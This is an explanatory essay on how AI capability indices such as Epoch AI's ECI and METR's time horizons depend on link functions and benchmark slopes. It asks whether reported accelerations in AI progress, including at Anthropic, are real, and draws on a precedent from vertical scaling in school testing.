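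The comparison is a strong reason to doubt that ability is proportional to hours. It's much weaker evidence for the logarithm in particular, because many other curves would also make the latest update look smaller.

### How the link function sets the gaps

The ECI doesn't have this problem, but the sizes of its gaps depend on its link function, the assumed curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. The table gives the two gaps in ability between successive models under five curves. Each curve has its own unit, so only the ratio of the two gaps can be compared between rows.

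| Link function | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (used for the ECI) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Straight line | 23 | 38 | 1.7 |

The logistic and normal curves are symmetrical about 50% and have nearly the same shape. The complementary log-log curve rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly, so a model needs less extra ability to get from 50% to 88% than on the first two. The log-log curve is the mirror image of the complementary log-log curve.

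The two lopsided curves correspond to different accounts of how a model succeeds. If a task needs only one good idea out of many, and each step in ability multiplies the expected number of good ideas by the same factor, success follows the complementary log-log curve. If any error ruins the task, and each step in ability divides the expected number of errors by the same factor, success follows the log-log curve. On this curve, the expected number of errors is 1.31 at a score of 27%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.13 at 88%, so moving from 27% to 50% cuts errors by a factor of 1.9, and moving from 50% to 88% cuts them by a factor of 5.4. There is no obvious reason why every benchmark should share a curve. Searching for a flaw in a program may be closer to the first case, and a long piece of bookkeeping closer to the second.

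Enough data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Lewis mentions that the logistic curve replaced the normal curve in chess ratings because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks provide less evidence, because the curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The R² was 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the logistic curve, so the choice made almost no difference to the fit.

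### Epoch AI's evidence for a speed-up in 2024

The most important claim that depends on these gaps is that the speed of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI tested this claim with ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025.

1. It picked out the 17 models that had the highest score so far when they were released.
2. It fitted one straight line to their scores over time.
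3. It then fitted two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break and keeping the one with the smallest errors.
4. It compared the two fits using AIC and BIC, which are measures that penalise a model for extra flexibility.

The best date for the break was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. AIC favoured the break by 13.5 to 1, and BIC by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, AIC favoured the break in 90% of the samples and BIC in about 80%.

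This is fairly good evidence that growth in ECI scores sped up, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the one for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the break with a smooth exponential, so a gradual acceleration might fit the data equally well. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a 40% speed-up.

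A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the following six months, added another observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML.

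Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. For those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI also filled in values for the days between releases to check whether frequent releases had made progress look faster than it was, and its main conclusions held.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers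 can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

All four measures also rely on the logistic curve, so their agreement doesn't test whether it is the right one.

### Whether sharper tests could bend the line

Lewis proposes that a change in the tests could have produced the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Lewis's analysis of Epoch AI's data, the new benchmarks had slopes that were on average about 1.5 times those of older ones. Without the fit's penalty on large slopes, the ratio was about 2.

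Suppose models improve by one unit in each of two years. In the first year, testers use a benchmark with a slope of 1, and the best score rises from 50% to 73%. In the second year, they use a new benchmark with a slope of 1.5, and the best score rises from 50% to 82%. With the correct slopes, the fit gives one unit of progress in each year. With both slopes set to 1, it would give 1.5 units in the second year, and steady progress would look like acceleration.

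The ECI estimates the slopes from models tested on both old and new benchmarks. But few models have been tested on both, and the estimate assumes that all the curves have the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, either sharper tests or faster progress could explain the same scores. If new benchmarks instead covered wider and wider ranges of ability, a real acceleration might look like a straight line.

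Lewis also suspects that the index has come to favor reasoning models. Adding reasoning benchmarks gives more weight to what these models do best, so they gain on the index even if their other abilities improve at the old rate. Two of Epoch AI's cross-checks loosely fit this suspicion. Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, didn't accelerate. Progress on the mathematics index did, and the one test in it from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the later tests.

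METR's tasks could have the same fault, because they combine different sets. About a quarter are single steps in software work that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. Longer tasks should show larger differences between models if they consist of many steps that all have to succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 8% of 50-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 61%. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

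This would also explain why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR counted all its attempts at short tasks as successes. Without those failures, a single curve can fit the steep decline on long tasks without being flattened to fit the short ones.

The timing doesn't fit well, however. Lewis puts the join between the two sets at a score of about 25%. In the results that Epoch AI republished, GPT-4 had already reached 36% in March 2023, and the best models were at about 50% when horizon growth sped up in October 2024. The move to longer tasks was therefore well under way more than a year before the speed-up. These scores come from METR's older tasks, and the join's effect could be gradual, but this part of the critique needs more support.

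Lewis also calls the evidence about slopes far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, and the fit may have allowed for this correctly. Or the difference in slopes may itself be an artefact, because most of the models in the data are recent and so score near 100% on old, easy benchmarks, where the curve is flat and its slope is hard to estimate.

### Refits that could test the critique

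The broad rise in ECI scores doesn't depend much on the choice of link function. Lewis found that the models' ranks, which contain no information about the sizes of the gaps, correlate with their ECI scores at about 0.97. He expects the general trend to hold under most reasonable link functions.

A high correlation between two scales is little evidence of whether progress has sped up, because they can correlate almost perfectly even when only one shows the rate of progress nearly doubling. Suppose scores on one scale rise by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15.5 points a year for two more, while scores on the other rise steadily throughout. The correlation between the two over the whole period is still 0.99.

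The 2024 bend would disappear completely only if each point above about 127, the best score at the time, represented just 54% as much ability as a point below it. This is a larger distortion than in the link-function example, where replacing the logistic curve with the complementary log-log shrinks the second gap by about 30% relative to the first. The ECI also combines benchmarks of many difficulties, so an easy benchmark may be near the top of its curve while a hard one is near the bottom, and some of the distortion should cancel. It wouldn't cancel if the curves changed shape steadily from easier benchmarks to harder ones, as Lewis worries they might.

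One reader of the essay proposed three tests:

- Refit the ECI with other common link functions and see whether the speed-up survives.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than it is.
- Allow a benchmark's slope to differ between models released before it and models released after it.

Lewis guessed that the speed-up would survive a change of link function and shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He wouldn't treat either result as proof that the speed-up was real, but he would count a failure as strong evidence against it. He suggested further tests, including refitting with only benchmarks that have similar slopes, and simulating how much the curves would have to vary to create a false bend. He conceded that a tilt towards reasoning might be correct if reasoning matters more for the most valuable work at higher levels of ability.

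None of these refits seems to have been published. Ho and colleagues came closest with the straight-line version, comparing how well the two curves fit the scores. That comparison doesn't show whether the bend in 2024 still appears.

### Comparing developers

Another test is to follow each developer's models separately. If a point above 127 represented less ability than a point below it, every developer's models would appear to improve faster after passing 127. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this didn't happen. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took the lead, so the industry trend became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving faster until late 2025.

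The scores that Epoch AI published with its 2024 finding support the first part of this account. The table shows the average gain per year between pairs of models. The middle model in each row scores about 127.

| Developer | Up to a score of about 127 | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 points a year (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo) | 15 points a year (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 12 points a year (Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus) | 13 points a year (Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5) |

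OpenAI's and Anthropic's models passed through the same part of the scale, but only OpenAI's scores clearly began to rise faster, so a stretch in the scale at that level can't explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because Claude 2's score has a 90% interval from 106 to 125.5. It is also weaker evidence against the possibility that the scale favours reasoning, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models and such a scale would have raised its scores before Anthropic's.

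### What depends on the slope

The question became more pressing in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this basis, Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

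Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall estimate was also about twofold, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. In the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

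The result also depends on where the analyst puts the break. An earlier article, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives Anthropic's calculations from the time of Claude Mythos Preview. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) with a break at the next version, Opus 4.6. After METR's report, dprkay (2026) redrew its graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also matched the data well.

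Nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the speed-up. Each company has doubled its speed once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic about a year later, so Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale training for reasoning. The speed-up would still be real, but this explanation casts doubt on METR's view that AI assistance caused most of it.

A company's safety commitments can depend on such estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seems to have passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The claim of two years' progress in one assumes that a point on Anthropic's index represents as much progress for its newest models as it did for models from 2024. If a point represented about half as much for the newest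 models, the same scores would show no acceleration. METR also drew on interviews and data about computing, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the index alone.

### The precedent from schools

Educational testers have had a similar problem for a century. To follow pupils' progress through school, they join tests for successive grades into one long scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. In 1925 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced a method for this, later known as absolute scaling. It assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each grade, and it compares neighbouring grades using questions that pupils in both have answered.

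Suppose 50% of third-graders answer question P correctly and 16% answer question Q correctly. If ability follows a bell curve, Q is one standard deviation harder than P. Among fourth-graders, 77% answer P correctly and 50% answer Q correctly, which puts the questions only 0.75 standard deviations apart. The questions haven't changed, so a standard deviation among fourth-graders must be 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as large as one among third-graders. On this scale, pupils' abilities spread out as they get older.

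Item response theory assumes a curve for each question but needn't assume a bell curve in each grade. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. The publisher of the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills, an American series of school tests, used Thurstone's method for one edition and item response theory for a later one. Scores spread out from grade to grade under Thurstone's method, suggesting that strong pupils pull away from weak ones, but drew together under item response theory, suggesting that weak pupils catch up. Later studies using item response theory had mixed results, partly because they made different choices in fitting the model.

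Both conclusions can be consistent with the same ranking of pupils. Suppose two third-graders score 20 and 40, and two eighth-graders score 60 and 100. The gap has grown from 20 points to 40. On a logarithmic scale, it has shrunk from one doubling to about three-quarters of a doubling.

In 1928, Thurstone used the growth with age in the spread of children's measured intelligence to look for a true zero. He extended the trend back to the age at which children would not differ at all, treated that point as the absolute zero of intelligence, and placed it around the time of birth. This method would not give a zero if the spread shrank with age, because extending the trend back would then make younger children differ more.

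School testers had much better data than Epoch AI has. Lewis points out that a test for people may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, whereas the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of them tested on a minority of the benchmarks. But as long as a 2023 model's weights are still available, evaluators can run it on a 2026 benchmark, while school testers can't find out how an eighth-grader would have done on a new test in third grade. Running more old models on new benchmarks, and new models on old ones, would give Epoch AI more direct evidence about whether the slopes have changed.
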